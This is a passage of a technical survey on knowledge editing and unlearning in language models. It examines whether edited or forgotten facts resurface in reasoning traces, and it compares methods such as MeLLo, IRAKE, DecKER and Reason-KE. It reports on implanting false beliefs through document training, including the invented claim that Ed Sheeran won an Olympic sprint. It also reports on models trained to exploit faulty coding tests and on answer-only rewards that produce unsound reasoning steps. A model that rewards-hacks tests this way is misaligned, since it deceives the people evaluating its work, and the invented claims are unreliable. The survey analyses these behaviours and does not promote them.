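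Training on documents can also implant very implausible claims in much larger models. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Training Qwen3.5-397B on documents that presented the claims as true raised its average belief in them from 2.5 to 92.4 percent. Belief still reached 88.6 percent when the documents carried long warnings that the claims were false. When the model instead read the documents and warnings in its prompt, without training on them, belief was only 15.3 percent, so it could evidently understand the warnings but still learned the claims from training. These scores include questions designed to challenge the belief, but they do not compare short thinking with long.

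A reply to the online summary of that work describes a failure that did occur during thinking. Its writer trained Kimi K2.5, another large model, on documents about a fictional magnitude 9 earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its trace and then dismissed it as fiction, such as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The writer later suspected that the training had been too weak. This is a single informal report that gives no failure rate, but it shows that document training does not always prevent a model from stating the edited fact and then rejecting it.

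*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt that an edit that survives questioning has replaced what the model learned before. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. In evaluations adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the model then endorsed this view when questioned directly, under adversarial prompts and in debate.

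Jose and Stastny then trained the model with reinforcement learning to exploit faulty coding tests. Models that learn this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, apparently because they associate it with bad behaviour in general. A prompt stating that the exploits were acceptable prevented the spread, but the documents did not. The document-trained models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents or the prompt. In a control experiment, documents that created a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical views, did shape later behaviour as intended, so the difficulty was in overriding an association the model already had.

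The result is relevant to reversion because editing a fact also overrides an existing association. It is only indirect evidence, however, because the edited belief was a judgement about behaviour rather than a fact such as an oven temperature, and the pressure came from further training rather than longer thinking. At most, it suggests that the original belief can still influence a model whose answers support the edited version whenever someone asks.

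The most important gap for reasoning-trained models is still the length of the traces. Nyandwi and colleagues allowed their models between 8,192 and 40,960 tokens per response, about 7 to 34 times the longest budget in the thinking-length experiment. Giving Qwen3-32B that many tokens for a question about baking would probably produce only more repetition. A harder test would be a task that needs a long trace anyway, such as planning a bakery's equipment and energy budget, where the model has to use the edited temperature at several points. Running this task on the same model after document training, after AlphaEdit, and with the fact in the prompt would show whether long traces restore the original fact, and for which kinds of edit.

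## What unlearning studies show about facts left in the trace

Few editing studies count how often the original fact appears in a trace when the final answer no longer gives it, but unlearning studies measure this directly. Unlearning trains a model to lose a fact without replacing it, usually for privacy, copyright or safety. The model should not state the fact anywhere, so a tester can treat every appearance in the trace as a failure and compare traces with answers.

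Unlearning is only partly comparable to editing, because an edit supplies a new fact to replace the original and unlearning does not. An edited model can use the new fact, or compare the two in its trace to decide which is right. An unlearned model that stops giving the original fact may refuse to answer, make something up or write nonsense. Unlearning studies can therefore show whether a change aimed at answers also affects the trace, but not how often an edited model would return to the original fact.

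### Clean answers with leaking traces

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, tested two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They first applied RMU, a standard method that pushes the model's internal states on unwanted text towards a random vector and holds its states on other text in place. A judge model, o3-mini, then put each trace into one of four categories:

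| Category | What the trace contains |
|---|---|
| C1 | Irrelevant content or unrelated reasoning |
| C2 | Additional knowledge relevant to the question or its answer |
| C3 | Correct elimination of at least one wrong option |
| C4 | Direct or indirect support for the correct answer |

Their trace-level score is the percentage of traces in C2, C3 or C4, so lower is better. R²MU in the next table is their own method.

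| Model and method | Correct answers | Leaking traces |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before unlearning | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| 8 billion, RMU | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| 8 billion, R²MU | 30.9 | 1.0 |
| 14 billion parameters, before unlearning | 75.7 | 86.5 |
| 14 billion, RMU | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| 14 billion, R²MU | 30.7 | 0.0 |

Guessing among four options would give 25 percent accuracy. RMU brought both models close to that, but between a fifth and nearly a third of their traces still leaked. The two columns don't show how often leaking traces led to correct answers, but if the models guessed whenever the trace was clean, the rate was roughly 54 percent for the smaller model and 43 percent for the larger one. An answer-only test would miss the leaking traces that ended in wrong answers. The leak score is broad, since it counts even a trace that only rules out one wrong option.

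Two simple remedies barely helped. On the smaller model, forcing an empty thinking block left the leak rate at 18.9 percent, and penalising words such as "wait" left it at 19.6. R²MU instead adds two terms to RMU's training objective:

ℓ = ℓ_RMU + αℓ_trace + βℓ_maths

The trace term applies the random-vector push to reasoning that the model generates from the unwanted text. The maths term keeps the model's states on worked mathematics traces close to what they were before unlearning. The smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning benchmarks without the maths term. When the term was included, the model solved 84 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 86 percent before unlearning.

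### What answer-only training leaves behind

In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) trained a distilled 8-billion-parameter model on 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors, then made it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. Each question has a reference trace as well as an answer. Later work such as *STaR* (2026) uses the same benchmark.

Yoon and colleagues score answers and traces separately from 0 to 1, where higher means more forgotten. For the trace, they match each of the M sentences s*ⱼ in the reference with the most similar sentence sᵢ that the model wrote:

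similarity = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(sᵢ, s*ⱼ)

This detects reasoning that the model has only reordered. They calculate this measure once for shared words and once for similar meaning, and get a third score from GPT-4o. They then subtract each score from 1 and take the harmonic mean of the results, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Training method | Answers, 1% | Traces, 1% | Answers, 5% | Traces, 5% |
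|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the old answer less likely | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Make the old trace less likely | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Answer "I don't know", trace untouched | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Reason towards "I don't know" | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Teaching the model to answer "I don't know" removed the facts from most answers but from almost none of the traces. Training on the trace alone also changed the answers. In the smallest test, which covered only two authors and 40 questions, it changed them more than training on the answers did, but this advantage disappeared when the model had to forget 5 percent of the data.

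Yoon and colleagues also tested the unlearned models with the thinking removed or cut to a short phrase, and forgotten answers sometimes came back. A model trained to refuse outright seemed to have forgotten everything after four passes through the data, but without its usual trace, its answers still overlapped heavily with the forgotten ones. The training may have tied the refusal to the normal trace format. Removing the thinking doesn't always have this effect. When Wang and colleagues removed it after RMU, answer accuracy stayed at about 31 percent. Still, an edit tested only with thinking on could fail with thinking off.

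### Replacing the trace or cutting it short

*CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) comes closer to editing because it trains the model to give a different answer. The model first generates a replacement answer and a trace that leads to it without the unwanted fact. In each round of training, the current model answers the question again, and the training makes the replacement trace and answer more likely relative to that new output, so it targets whatever the model currently leaks.

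On the smallest R-TOFU set, CiPO scored 0.549 for answers and 0.545 for traces. Before unlearning, the same model scored 0.12 for answers and 0.06 for traces, so the trace score of 0.08 in Yoon and colleagues' answer-only test indicates almost no forgetting.

Li, Chen and Ding also used 260 questions about real public figures, whom the model had learned about in its original training. They tried to remove half of these facts and keep the rest. The trace column gives the judge's average leak score as a percentage, not a count of traces.

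| Method | Unwanted facts answered correctly | Leak score for traces | Other facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80.0 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Answer "I don't know", trace untouched | 5.4 | 63.5 | 10.4 |
| R²MU | 34.9 | 45.4 | 70.4 |
| CiPO | 31.8 | 44.5 | 81.5 |

CiPO kept the other facts best. Its abstract refers to "completely removing" the knowledge, but a leak score of 44.5 is far from complete removal. The scores measure only how much of the old fact remains, and an editor would need to know how often the model used the invented fact.

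*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes while the model writes. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence. When it detects the first leak, REDaCT discards that sentence and everything after it, inserts learned vectors that steer the model towards a refusal, and lets the model continue. On R-TOFU, no answer leaked, and the trace scores were 1.000, 0.977 and 0.983 for the three set sizes. General performance stayed within 0.016 of its original 0.787.

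Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that this is suppression. The classifier flagged a sentence for all 400 questions in the largest set, so the model still knew the facts and would have stated them. The vectors had also been trained on the test questions. On new, indirect questions, which are a fairer test, the answers still did not reveal the facts, and the trace scores were between 0.92 and 0.99.

Their judge sorts answers into leaks, inventions, nonsense and refusals, which shows what replaced the forgotten fact. On the two larger sets, more than 92 percent of the answers that didn't leak were inventions with three gradient-based methods. In an editing test, these would be wrong answers but not reversions to the original fact.

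### How a trace score can mislead

Nonsense can score well on measures of forgetting. In Maccoby and Wang's tests, R²MU produced incoherent output on at least 95 percent of the questions about forgotten authors. For one question, R²MU's trace was 1,523 fragments of punctuation, while REDaCT's trace restated the question and stopped, and the model then answered that it wasn't sure. On R-TOFU's measure of meaning, the punctuation scored 0.88 for forgetting and the refusal 0.35, because the refusal shared harmless phrases with the reference trace. R²MU's output scored better than REDaCT's on both similarity measures for 96 percent of the 400 questions. Wang and colleagues' categories have a similar weakness, since C1 can include both nonsense and sensible reasoning about something else.

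It is less clear how often R²MU breaks a model. Li, Chen and Ding reported middling forgetting scores for it on the same benchmark, which doesn't look like collapse. They also found that the model released with R-TOFU could solve no grade-school math problems even before unlearning, so they trained their own. Maccoby and Wang used the released model for their main results, but R²MU also broke down on a second model they trained themselves.

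Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, question what a gap between traces and answers means. They trained a model on 60 fictional authors, each with a distinctive planted phrase (a canary), and then applied unlearning to the answers only. When given the first six words of a phrase, the model produced the whole phrase in 83 percent of traces and 60 percent of answers.

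That gap of 23 points suggests that the model still holds facts missing from its answers, but the gap alone can't measure what the weights contain, because the answer rate depends heavily on what comes before the answer. With the weights fixed, replacing the trace with a short neutral sentence lowered the answer rate to 37 percent in one run and raised it from 68 to 100 percent in a second run with a different random seed. In 12 of the 14 cases where only the trace had the phrase, the answer had repeated the opening words and stopped.

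On another model, the gap was −92 points. More than 60 percent of outputs lacked the end-of-thinking marker, and the scoring program counted all the text in those outputs as the answer. Counting it as the trace instead would have made the gap +92 points.

The experiment's design caused part of the original gap. The model had learned to recite each author's biography in its trace, and the unlearning did not target that recitation. Yoon and colleagues' answer-only test has the same design. The results for real people are better evidence that traces also leak facts for other reasons, because the model had learned those facts without such recitation.

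### Forbidding the name in the trace

A leaked fact matters more if the model uses it to reach the answer. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) describes a person without naming them and asks which of several other facts is about the same person. Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and told the model not to mention the person's name while thinking. Accuracy fell from 100 to 63 percent.

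This result supports the idea that writing down the middle entity helps a model reach the next fact. Earlier tests had examined this only by supplying the entity in the prompt. The evidence is weaker than Maharjan and Liu claim when they call it "direct causal evidence." They chose questions the model had already answered correctly, so accuracy would probably drop somewhat on any second attempt with random sampling. They also report no control with a different instruction of similar length. The 63 percent figure is odd, because 63 percent of 50 questions is 31.5. They also don't make clear whether they tested the original model or an unlearned one.

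In a separate test, facts about Elon Musk were unlearned from Qwen3-8B. The model's traces still named him in about 90 percent or more of the questions, and it answered 58 to 69 percent correctly. For obscure people, the traces never gave the name, but accuracy was still 60 to 90 percent. Searching those traces for the name would have found no leak, although the model could still connect the facts.

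### Other routes to the same fact

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* whether facts stay forgotten when a question reaches them indirectly. They compare six unlearning methods on three models, using direct questions and six kinds of multi-hop question. Their test is close to what Indirect Fact Recovery measures after an edit.

The usual tests, which use direct questions and simple chains, often overstated forgetting. One method removed 63.5 percent of a model's original accuracy on simple chains but only 27.6 percent on another kind of question. In a few cases, accuracy on indirect questions rose after unlearning. No method combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and preserved reasoning ability. An edit that passes a test with one kind of multi-hop question may therefore fail with another.

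### What an editor can borrow

An editor should count appearances of the original fact in the trace separately from those in the answer. Grounded success doesn't separate the two. The editor also shouldn't count nonsense, or traces with no end marker, as free of the original fact.

The other thing to borrow is a control model that never held the fact. Before unlearning, Yoon and colleagues' trained model scored 0.74 for word overlap with the answers it was due to forget, but a model that had never seen the authors still scored 0.40. Complete forgetting should therefore bring the score to about 0.40, not zero. The share of the learned overlap that remains is

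(score after − control score) / (score before − control score)

If unlearning brought the overlap down to 0.50, about 28 percent of what the model had learned would remain. Dividing 0.50 by 0.74 would instead give 67 percent.

An editor can test for reversion with an invented landmark, since every current language model has probably learned where the Eiffel Tower is and so can't serve as a control. One copy of a model first learns that the invented landmark is in Lisbon, and a second copy, the control, does not. Both then receive the same edit, which places the landmark in London. If "Lisbon" appears as the location in 20 percent of the first copy's traces and 5 percent of the control's, guessing could account for 5 percentage points, and the other 15 are evidence of reversion. Reversion could be more common for a famous landmark, because a fact learned in a short training run may be easier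 to displace than one that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data.

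## Methods that make reasoning use the edited fact

Most methods that try to make a model reason with an edited fact store the fact as text outside the model's weights and supply it during reasoning. Some check each reasoning step against a store of edits. Others train the model once, before any edits are made, to reason from the edits in its prompt, as CRANE did for a model that takes images as input. The main alternatives are to train the fact into the weights with many varied examples, as CaKE and synthetic document finetuning do, or to adjust how the model chooses each token, as DISCO does.

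### MeLLo: checking each answer against the store

*MQuAKE* introduced MeLLo in 2023 along with the benchmark, and many later systems build on MeLLo. It saves each edit as a sentence and uses a retriever, a program that finds the saved sentence closest in meaning to a query. The table shows MeLLo's steps on a question that asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen. The relevant edit makes her husband, Jared Kushner, a citizen of Canada.

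| Subquestion | Answer from memory | Closest edit in the store | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron | Jared Kushner |
| What is Jared Kushner's country of citizenship? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada | Canada |
| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital of the United States is Seattle | Ottawa |

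The model generates one subquestion at a time and answers it from memory. It then checks whether the retrieved edit contradicts that answer and revises the answer if it does. In the second row, the original fact appears in the text, but the model corrects it before continuing. If it had missed the contradiction, its next subquestion would have been about the capital of the United States, and a different edit would have led it to Seattle.

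MeLLo needs no training and no access to the weights, but it retrieves edits less reliably from a large store. With GPT-3.5, it answered 52.1 percent of the benchmark's items correctly when the store held the edits for one item, and 30.9 percent when it held the edits for all 3,000. The share of items for which it retrieved every necessary edit fell from 88 to 60 percent. An item needs about two edits on average, so 60 percent per item corresponds to roughly 77 percent per edit if the searches are independent.

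Even when MeLLo retrieved all the edits, it answered at least a quarter of the questions incorrectly. *MQuAKE* reports 73.1 percent accuracy in these cases, but the figures above imply at most 59 percent (52.1/88.1), so the 73.1 may date from before the team corrected the dataset.

### DeepEdit and EditCoT

In DeepEdit, the model writes its next reasoning step without using subquestions, and the retriever finds the edits closest to that step. The written step and the retrieved edits are all candidates for the next step. The same model checks that each candidate does not repeat an earlier step, fits the previous step, agrees with the edits and is relevant to the question. Among the candidates that pass, DeepEdit prefers retrieved edits over the model's own step. If the reasoning reaches a dead end, DeepEdit goes back and tries another candidate.

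In an example from *DeepEdit*, the question is on which continent the writer of *1984* died, and the edits place George Orwell's death in Bucharest and Bucharest in North America. MeLLo generated a question directly about the continent and answered "Europe". It retrieved the edit about Orwell's death but kept its answer, presumably because the real Bucharest is in Europe. DeepEdit used the same edit as a reasoning step, so its next step was about Bucharest, which led to the second edit and the correct answer.

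DeepEdit's checks require a capable model. With GPT-3.5 and a store holding all the edits from a 2,002-item version of the benchmark, DeepEdit scored 53.7 percent and MeLLo scored 25.1 percent. With Llama-2-7B, DeepEdit scored 12.9 percent and MeLLo 11.8 percent. Llama-2's checks were right about 80 percent of the time. If the four checks err independently, a valid step would pass all four about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴).

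DeepEdit's largest gain was on 429 items with four edits each, where it scored 48.0 percent with GPT-3.5, compared with 1.6 percent for MeLLo. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, ran it on the same items with GPT-4o-mini and got only 7.2 percent, even though they accepted an item if any of three wordings succeeded and the original test used only the first.

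EditCoT, from Wang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, lets the model finish a trace before changing anything:

1. The unedited model answers the question and then writes a trace that leads to its answer.
2. Each step of the trace serves as a query to the store. The model judges whether the retrieved edit contradicts the trace, supports it or has nothing to do with it.
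3. If there is a contradiction, a second model, the editor, rewrites the trace to fit the edit. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no contradiction remains or the process reaches a limit.
4. The unedited model answers again, using the final trace.

One example question is which continent the music of Sérgio Mendes comes from. The first trace goes from bossa nova to Brazil to South America. The edited fact is that bossa nova came from the German Empire, so the editor changes the country and then the continent, and the answer becomes Europe. The first trace will normally contain the original fact, so a tester should look for reversion only in the final trace.

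The editor is a copy of the model trained on a few hundred examples. Wang and colleagues made these examples by having the model write pairs of reasoning traces that began the same way, one with Wikipedia passages to consult and one without, and keeping the pairs that later conflicted. On 300 MQuAKE questions, accuracy fell from 40.3 to 29.7 percent when Llama-3-8B without this training did the rewriting.

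EditCoT is more flexible than MeLLo because it doesn't require facts in the form of triples. On multiple-choice questions about changes in Chinese law, it scored 58.3 percent, against 47.2 for the best alternative. On MQuAKE with Llama-3-8B, a method called RAE scored 54.1 percent, against 35.4 for EditCoT. RAE arranges facts in a graph and searches it for a path to the answer. In that test, RAE could also look up unedited facts in outside sources, while EditCoT had to recall them.

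### Edit skipping

MeLLo's mistake about Orwell is an example of what Liu and colleagues call edit skipping. The model splits the question in a way that doesn't match the stored edit, so the retriever misses the edit or the model detects no conflict with it. The model then answers with the original fact from its weights.

A model can miss an edit when its subquestion is broader or narrower than the edited fact. If the edit places the Eiffel Tower in the city of London and the model generates a subquestion about which country the tower is in, it may answer "France" without detecting the conflict with the edit. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, the edit placed Los Angeles in Asia, but the system generated a subquestion about which state Los Angeles is in. Its reasoning then continued from the true answer, California, instead of the edit.

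When a system fails to retrieve an edit, the final answer looks the same as when it retrieves the edit but the model rejects it. The two failures need different fixes. A tester can tell them apart by recording which edits the system retrieved and what it did with them.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, IRAKE, looks in the store before splitting the question:

1. It retrieves the three edits most similar to the whole question and has the model choose the most useful one, if any.
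2. It shows the model the question that this edit answers, such as "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?", as a guide to the next subquestion. It withholds the edited fact, because a statement that contradicts the model's memory could disturb its reasoning.
3. It also shows how an earlier, similar question was split, if the store of solved cases contains one.
4. The model writes its subquestion, and a stricter search looks for an edit that answers it.
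5. The model rewrites the original question to include what it has found so far, and the process repeats.

The edit that IRAKE retrieves to guide a reasoning step can lead the model to ask the wrong question. For example, one question concerned the country where the musical work *Danse Macabre* originated, and the relevant edit named that country. The retriever could instead pick an edit about who wrote *Danse Russe*, which would prompt the model to ask who wrote *Danse Macabre*. IRAKE therefore saves an unguided version of each step and returns to it if the guided reasoning ends without finding an edit.

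With Llama-3-8B and all the edits in the store, IRAKE answered 55.2 percent of the 2,002 items correctly. Removing the guiding question lowered its score to 42.1 percent, while removing the ability to go back lowered it only to 54.1 percent. The solved cases came from MQuAKE, so IRAKE had examples in the benchmark's style that the other methods lacked. Without these cases it scored 51.6 percent, still well above the 36.8 percent of PokeMQA, the best of the other methods. PokeMQA follows a procedure similar to MeLLo's but uses a small trained classifier to decide whether an edit applies.

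### Planning before the facts go in

Even after the system has found the right edit, that edit can also disturb the model's reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* tested this by comparing the model's plan before and after an edit. The plan is the ordered list of relations the model follows, such as city and then country. An edit that moves the tower to London changes the answers to both steps but not the steps, so the plan should stay the same.

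The test used 300 MQuAKE questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with MEMIT, MeLLo, PokeMQA and EditCoT. GPT-4o-mini extracted the relations from each trace. For plans r₁ to rₙ and r′₁ to r′ₘ,

similarity = [Σᵢ sim(rᵢ, r′ᵢ)] / max(n, m)

where the sum runs over the positions that both plans have, and sim measures how close two relations are in meaning. An unchanged plan scores 1. No method exceeded 0.65, and methods with more similar plans tended to answer more questions correctly after the edit.

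The evidence is strongest for MeLLo and PokeMQA. Before the edit, both systems ran the same way with the original facts in the store, so the two runs differed mainly in whether the stored facts conflicted with the model's memory. However, the formula probably exaggerates the damage because it compares plans position by position. If a plan changes from "city, country" to "city, region, country" and mismatched relations score zero, the similarity is only 0.33, even though the longer plan is sound.

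The proposed remedy, DecKER, has the model write its plan before it sees any edit. The model leaves a blank for each entity the question doesn't name and notes the type of entity that belongs there. In the Eiffel Tower example, the plan might be "The Eiffel Tower is in X (a city). X is in Y (a country)." Since the plan doesn't mention Paris or London, the model can't build on the original fact or dispute the edited one at this stage.

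DecKER then fills the blanks in order. For each step, it searches the store and accepts the best-matching edit if its score is high and clearly above the second best. If only one of these conditions holds, the model decides whether the edit applies. When an edit applies, DecKER copies its object into the blank and every later use of that blank. For example, if the object for X is London, the model then only has to complete "London is in Y". When no edit applies, the model fills the blank from memory.

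A slower version writes six plans, keeps the three that the model generated with the most certainty, and chooses the answer whose entities best fit the expected types. It raised accuracy from 42.1 to 49.8 percent on Qwen2.5-7B but only from 57.8 to 59.0 percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

DecKER is designed to produce the same plan before and after an edit, so the similarity between plans is not evidence that they are correct. The method also needs questions that the model can plan without knowing the answers to the early steps. It would suit "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" better than a request to plan a trip to the tower from Berlin, because the route depends on whether the tower is in Paris or London.

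### Comparing the step-checking methods

Two tests each compared several of these methods on a single model, with all edits in the store. The first three columns come from Liu and colleagues, who used Llama-3-8B and 2,002 items. The last column comes from the DecKER experiments, which used Llama-3.1-8B and 3,000 items. "Correct path" is the percentage of items for which every step matched the expected chain.

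| Method | Correct answer | Correct path | Seconds per item | Correct answer, DecKER test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 11.0 |
| DeepEdit | 17.8 | 9.5 | 18.1 | 8.9 |
| PokeMQA | 36.8 | 25.0 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
| EditCoT | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 36.0 |
| IRAKE | 55.2 | 44.8 | 14.6 | Not tested |
| RAE | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 54.3 |
| DecKER | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 57.8 |

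We can't rank IRAKE and DecKER from these figures, because PokeMQA's score differs by 20 points between the two tests, far more than the gap between IRAKE and DecKER. The weight editors did much worse in both tests. MEMIT scored 6.3 percent with chain-of-thought prompts in the first and 6.8 percent in the second.

Only Liu and colleagues scored the reasoning path as well as the answer. About half of MeLLo's correct answers had a correct path (7.3 of 14.3), compared with about four fifths of IRAKE's. A larger share of IRAKE's correct answers therefore used the edited facts, which answer scores alone would not show.

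The size of the gains depends on the model. IRAKE led PokeMQA by 18 points on Llama-3-8B but by only 6 on the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the DecKER test, MeLLo dropped to 1.7 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. These systems need the model to follow a strict format from a few examples, so a model that does this badly will fail for reasons unrelated to the edit.

The methods' scores were closer on real changes, such as a new head of government. With Qwen2.5-7B, EditCoT scored 74.5 percent on these and DecKER's slower version scored 70.8 percent. The set of real changes has only 96 edits, so finding the right one is easier.

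### Reason-KE: training a model to sort the edits

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, replaced the repeated lookups with a single trace. Their method, Reason-KE, puts the edits in the prompt and trains the model to work through four stages. In their example, the prompt states that Roblin Park is in New South Wales, and the question asks for the capital of the state where the park is:

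1. *Acknowledge the update.* The model restates that Roblin Park is in New South Wales.
2. *Judge its relevance.* The question depends on the state, which the update gives.
3. *Apply or ignore it.* The model decides to use the new location.
4. *Reason.* The park is in New South Wales, whose capital is Sydney, so the answer is Sydney.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote such traces for 9,218 MQuAKE items, given the question, the edits and the correct answer. A tenth of the prompts also contained irrelevant edits, called distractors. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the traces. Training took about two hours on four processors.

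The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 3,000 test items. RAE and EditCoT are the two strongest baselines that ran on the same model. Their figures are averages over all the items.

| Method and questions | No distractors | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-KE, two facts needed | 97.0 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Reason-KE, three facts | 88.9 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Reason-KE, four facts | 95.6 | 85.8 | 81.1 |
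| Reason-KE, all | 93.8 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| Same training data, answers only | 92.0 | 50.6 | 38.4 |
| RAE | 78.8 | 71.0 | 67.9 |
| EditCoT | 62.6 | 32.6 | 33.9 |

The model trained on answers only is the most informative comparison because it had the same training questions. Learning to write the trace added 2 points without distractors and 49 points with four. Written reasoning helped here mainly by letting the model decide which edits to use. A version trained without distractors still scored 86 percent with four of them, so this benefit did not depend on practice with distractors.

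Wu and colleagues also report that distractors hardly affect Reason-KE when the answer is the object of one of the supplied edits. Accuracy on these items, which make up 1,852 of the 3,000, stayed at about 97 percent. Subtracting them from the totals shows that accuracy on the other 1,148, where the model must go beyond the edits to reach the answer, fell from about 89 percent without distractors to 73 percent with four. Questions like the one about the tower's country belong to this harder group.

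### Trained systems against untrained baselines

Wu and colleagues report that Reason-KE beat RAE, the strongest baseline, by 17.6 points. But Reason-KE had been trained on thousands of MQuAKE items and RAE had not, so the lead reflects both the method and training on the benchmark. MeLLo and PokeMQA ran on DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, because they did badly on Qwen. The stronger model should help them, but it doesn't replace training on the benchmark's relations and style of question.

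Reason-KE led EditCoT by an average of 47 points on MQuAKE. On three parts of DUNE, a collection of edits written as free text, it led by only 5 points for arithmetic, 4 for new information and 0.2 for science. The difference between the benchmarks suggests how much Reason-KE's training matters. EditCoT's editor was also trained, but on questions from a different source than either benchmark.

Wu and colleagues state that their training and test items don't overlap, and the published counts support them, although *MQuAKE* describes the 3,000 test items as a sample from the 9,218 used for training. The larger set contains 436 items with four edits, and *DeepEdit* found 429 of them outside the 3,000, so at most seven can be in both sets. If the 3,000 were a sample, all 268 of their four-edit items would be in both. The two sets still use the same relations, and the same program wrote their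 questions.

Reason-KE also had the advantage that its prompt always contained every edit the question needed, whereas MeLLo, IRAKE and DecKER had to find the edits among thousands. With a retriever that, like MeLLo's, found all the needed edits for 60 percent of items, Reason-KE's score would fall from 87.5 percent to about 52 percent (0.60 × 0.875), plus any items it answered correctly by luck. This rough estimate puts Reason-KE in the same range as IRAKE and DecKER.

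The traces may also be less sound than the answers suggest. *Reason-KE++* (2025) finds that Reason-KE's training teaches the model to imitate the format of the four stages more than to reason from the edits. In one failure, the trace had the right headings, but the model returned to the original fact, going from "NASA" to "Houston" despite a contradicting edit.

*Reason-KE++* adds reinforcement learning that rewards the intermediate steps, including how the model splits the question and whether each partial answer is right. This raised accuracy on the 3,000 items from 90.2 to 95.5 percent. Rewarding only the final answer also raised answer accuracy, but the accuracy of the steps fell to 19 percent. A developer who checked only the answers would have thought this training had worked, which is a strong reason to score the reasoning trace of any system trained with reinforcement learning.

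### CoT2Edit: a wider range of edits

CoT2Edit, the method in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, trains the model on facts inside passages as well as on single statements. A language model wrote reasoning traces for 2,000 MQuAKE items and about 1,000 items whose edits were embedded in passages, and the developers kept only the traces that reached the correct answer. They then generated about 10,000 more examples from the entities and relations in HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, and checked the answers against an outside source.

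Training begins with the example traces and continues with reinforcement learning, which uses the reward

R = R_accuracy + R_format

The first part of the reward is for a correct answer, and the second is for a marked-off trace that contains words such as "step" or "knowledge". After each round, outputs with high rewards are added to the training data for the next. Neither part of the reward checks whether the trace uses the edited fact, so it could encourage the same fault that *Reason-KE++* found with answer-only rewards. The published scores cover only answers, so they can't show whether this happens.

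Training on example traces or with reinforcement learning gives most of the benefit on its own. On CounterFact, the untrained Llama-3-8B gave the edited answer 55 percent of the time when it had the retrieved edit. This rose to 91 percent after training on example traces alone, 87 percent after reinforcement learning alone and 94 percent after both. Untrained baselines such as IKE are therefore at a large disadvantage in this comparison too.

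The developers tested transfer with ConvSent, a task that requires changing the sentiment a model expresses about a topic. They had not trained CoT2Edit on this task, but they did write a prompt for it. On Llama-3-8B, CoT2Edit scored 87.3 percent with 1,000 edits and 85.2 percent with 10,000, while AlphaEdit fell from 76.1 to 53.1 percent. This is good evidence that CoT2Edit can handle a new kind of instruction and a growing store of edits. It is weaker evidence about factual reasoning, because changing the tone of a reply doesn't require a chain of facts.

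The MQuAKE results are harder to interpret. CoT2Edit scored 92 percent on what its developers treat as a test of multi-hop reasoning, and AlphaEdit scored 74 percent. In the DecKER test, AlphaEdit answered only 7 percent of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions correctly with a similar model. AlphaEdit's two scores almost certainly measure different abilities, so CoT2Edit's 92 percent isn't comparable to DecKER's 58 percent.

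CoT2Edit retrieves only the edit most similar to the question. If a question depends on two edits, at least one will be missing from the prompt, and the model must rely on its memory for that step. The trained model also seems to apply edits even when they are irrelevant to the question. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B, only 73 percent of unrelated answers stayed unchanged, compared with 100 percent for EditCoT and IKE.

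Its advantage over EditCoT is speed. In a small test with ten edits, it took 1.9 seconds per question, compared with 4.1 for EditCoT and 1.7 for IKE.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on how many edits there are, whether the developer can train the model, and how long users can wait.

| Situation | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A few edits, no access to the weights | Put the edits in the prompt and have the model judge which apply, as SCR does | Irrelevant edits can mislead an untrained model |
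| Thousands of edits, no access to the weights, slower answers acceptable | IRAKE or DecKER | Several model calls per question, and a missed edit lets the original fact return |
| Thousands of edits, access to the weights, quick answers needed | Train on example traces, as Reason-KE and CoT2Edit do, and add a retriever | The retriever limits accuracy, and the model may apply edits where they don't belong |
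| The edit must work with nothing added to the prompt | CaKE or synthetic document finetuning | Each new set of facts needs more training |

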